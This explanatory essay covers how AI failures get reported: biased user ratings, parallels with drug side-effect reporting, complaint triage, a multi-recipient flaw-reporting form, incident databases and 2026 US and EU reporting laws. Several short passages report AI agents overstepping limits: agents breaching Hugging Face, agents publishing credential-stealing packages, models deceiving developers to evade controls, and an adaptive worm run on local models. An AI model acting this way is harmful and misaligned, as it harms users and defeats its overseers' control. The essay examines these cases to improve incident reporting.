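Users rarely rate answers. The developers in the Google study rated 0.6% of the assistant's answers, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. Visitors to the website of *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a research chatbot, rated about 7% of the larger model's answers, perhaps because they had come to try it out. Users more often show satisfaction or dissatisfaction in their messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) found such signs in 12.8% of 148,715 ChatGPT conversations with more than one exchange, and dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by about 2.5 to 1.

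For a large service, the main problem with user ratings is that the people who respond are not typical, and a larger sample does not correct that. The low response rate matters less, because ratings in 2% of 10 million daily conversations would still provide 200,000 rated conversations a day.

If 1,000 of 10,000 conversations go badly, and 6% of the dissatisfied users and 1% of the satisfied ones leave a rating, the team gets 60 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up. The apparent failure rate is 40%, four times the real one. If a designer then makes the buttons less prominent and only half as many satisfied users click, the team still gets 60 thumbs-down but only 45 thumbs-up. The apparent failure rate rises to 57%, although the answers are as good as before. Ratings can still be useful for spotting changes, but only if the team knows that the way it collects them has stayed the same. Checking a random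 sample of unrated conversations would show whether the answers had become worse.

People also cannot report errors that they don't recognise. A parent who gets a confident but wrong answer about how much medicine to give a child will probably be grateful. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that users may be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one. Crowdworkers who reviewed user ratings of the smaller *BlenderBot 3* model disagreed with 30% of likes and 21% of dislikes. These figures show that one person's rating is weak evidence about one answer, although they don't measure mistakes, since two people can disagree without either being wrong.

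*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) similarly concludes that feedback in users' messages is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. Negative messages can also follow a vague question or a justified refusal. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an angry reply may be a sign that the safeguards work.

### Lessons from drug side effects

Medicine has decades of experience with voluntary reporting, but most side effects still go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% are reported to the authorities. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management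 in hospital settings*.

A reporting rate of 5% would hide many small problems. If a chatbot's bad advice harms ten people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the company has a 60% chance of receiving no reports. If it harms 50 people, that chance is still about 8%. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a rare failure has stopped.

Reporting rates vary too much for a team to correct for this by multiplying every count by 20. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. Reporting rates for AI could be higher or lower than for drugs. Clicking a button takes less effort than filling in a medical form, but doctors are trained to recognise side effects, while chatbot users often have no way to tell that an answer is false.

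Publicity inflates the number of reports. People tend to report more problems with newly introduced drugs, which is known as the Weber effect, and media attention or a change in the law can also produce a wave of reports. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* concludes that nobody can tell how much each of these effects contributes to the total.

The same thing can happen when a popular post claims that a chatbot has got worse. Users start looking for faults, find some that were always there, and complain. The number of complaints may triple without any change in the system. To find out whether the system has changed, the team can check whether the failure rate in its random sample has also risen, and whether the new complaints describe a specific fault that began on a particular day. It should not dismiss the complaints as hysteria, because those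 about Claude Code in 2026 turned out to have real causes.

### How a complaint becomes evidence

In another invented case, 20 customers complain in one week that the retailer's refund agent wrongly refused their claims. The support team first has to decide which complaints are likely to share a cause. A language model can group messages that describe the same symptom, but one fault may cause several symptoms, as the Claude Code caching bug did, so the team should also group the complaints by date, product and software version.

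Those details are often missing. AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that a useful report must include the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The retailer can solve this by attaching the version and settings automatically when a customer presses "report a problem".

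Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure. Because a language model's answers vary, one correct answer is weak evidence that the fault is absent. If a request triggers the fault one time in ten, an engineer who tries it ten times still has a 35% chance of missing the fault, and needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The engineer also needs the original conditions, including the earlier conversation and the tools the agent could use.

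Matching the complaints to recent changes can narrow the search for a cause before anyone reproduces the failure. Suppose 10% of customers were using a new version of the agent, and six of the 20 complaints came from them. If the new version were no worse, six or more of the complaints would come from its users only about 1% of the time. That is a strong hint that the new version is at fault, but not proof, because customers who notice a change may be quicker to complain.

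The team then decides what to handle first based on how much harm each fault does, how many people it affects, and whether it is still happening. A wrongly refused refund can usually wait until the next morning, but after a credible report that the agent has sent one customer's address to another, someone should switch off that function immediately, before trying to reproduce the fault.

Replying to customers who report problems lets the team ask for missing details and for permission to read the conversation, which privacy rules might otherwise prevent. The team can also ask them to try again after the repair, in case the engineers fixed a different problem. Customers who never hear back have little reason to report the next failure.

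### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers find problems that ordinary users rarely encounter, and their reports often include the steps to reproduce them. These reports cover flaws as well as incidents. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a flaw as any condition or behaviour that could allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A trick that makes a chatbot reveal private files is a flaw even before anyone has used it, and it is best reported at that stage.

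The main obstacle is that researchers often don't know where to send such a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know some of the systems existed. The forms asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information, used incompatible categories, and covered different problems. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

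The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, but there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors. A researcher who wants to warn five companies may have to fill out five different forms. If the researcher warns only one, the other four may stay vulnerable.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to many recipients. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, they get advice on contacting the proper authorities and the report goes no further, because even possessing the material can be illegal. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. They can download the finished report or send it to the developers, security agencies and databases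 they choose, in a machine-readable format.

The design followed consultations with 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers also tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. But *FLARE-AI* has no results yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Easier distribution also means that a mistaken report sent to ten companies takes up the time of ten teams. A report on an unrepaired flaw is valuable to attackers, which is one reason the system does not store reports centrally.

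### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents so that others can learn from them. They are most useful for showing that a kind of failure is possible. A hospital planning to buy a chatbot can look up what has gone wrong elsewhere and add those cases to its tests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that such knowledge is especially valuable for general-purpose systems, because people use them in so many fields that auditors cannot foresee every harm before release.

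Incident databases are a poor guide to how common failures are. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria. Journalists write about a lawyer who cites invented cases, but seldom about a thousand people who get slightly wrong tax advice. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents may rise even if the systems stay the same.

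The databases also do not record how often people use each system. If one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and another has four, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users. To compare them, a regulator needs usage figures and reports that do not depend on the press.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws now require companies to report some incidents. The rules in California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

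| Law | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report them within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Report them, and undergo yearly independent audits | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay" | In force |
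| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents | Little practical effect expected before December 2027 |

Under California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's audits of large frontier developers.

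It is less clear when the EU's rules for high-risk systems take effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so formally they may already apply, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems do not apply yet.

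Once Article 73 of the EU AI Act takes full effect, providers will have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in the most severe cases, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting a practical 15 day playbook*. They can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system meant to let authorities identify harmful patterns.

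### Whether the laws would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The three US states share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this definition to the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents and conclude that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report it.

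Their main objection is that a developer must answer difficult questions before it knows whether to report. It has to decide whether the agents acted deceptively and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, even though governments want reports partly to help answer such questions. A developer that is unsure can conclude in good faith that it does not have to report.

The EU's definition has a similar weakness. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's list of serious incidents includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which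 its agents flooded a public library of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The deadlines can also discourage monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that California require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

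It also recommends that California base reporting on events a company can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, rather than on judgements about catastrophe. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone was harmed, and near misses too. This is the better approach, because reporting is meant to help people learn from events before they become disasters. The state may well move in this direction, since a governor's order has directed officials to recommend a definition that covers such losses of control.

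Other companies may learn little from the reports under current rules. California and New York exempt them from public records laws. California will publish only anonymised totals, the first due on 1 January 2027, and its law does not provide for sharing reports with other developers whose systems might have the same weakness. Secrecy can protect a system while it has an unrepaired flaw, but it could end once the developer has fixed the flaw.

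### Agents and open models outside the rules

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (October 2026) argued that New York's law covers the wrong set of systems. It applies to models trained with enormous computing power, but a smaller model can do serious damage if someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. In June, University of Toronto researchers had shown that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads between devices) that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

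Open models create another gap in reporting. If a small company builds a payment agent on an open model and the agent empties a customer's account, the model's developer may never hear of it, and the small company has no duty to report it under the frontier laws. Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and extending reporting to the companies that host and deploy models.

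The case for including deployers is strong, since they receive the complaints and see the outcomes. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that California take a smaller step and require frontier developers to report incidents with any of their models, including those below the computing threshold. That would cover a small but capable model from a large laboratory, though not the payment agent.

A much broader duty might overwhelm the authorities. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the AI oversight office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If 10,000 companies each sent one report a year, the office would receive about 40 a working day. A sensible compromise would be to ask small companies for a short standard notice, and only when an agent has moved money, damaged data or entered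 someone else's system without permission. Matias and Zhang also call for cheaper ways to report and for common standards. Without common standards, officials could not compare the notices.

A reporting duty will not produce reports from criminals who download a model to attack people, but their victims can report the attacks, as Hugging Face did in July. California already accepts reports from the public, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models.
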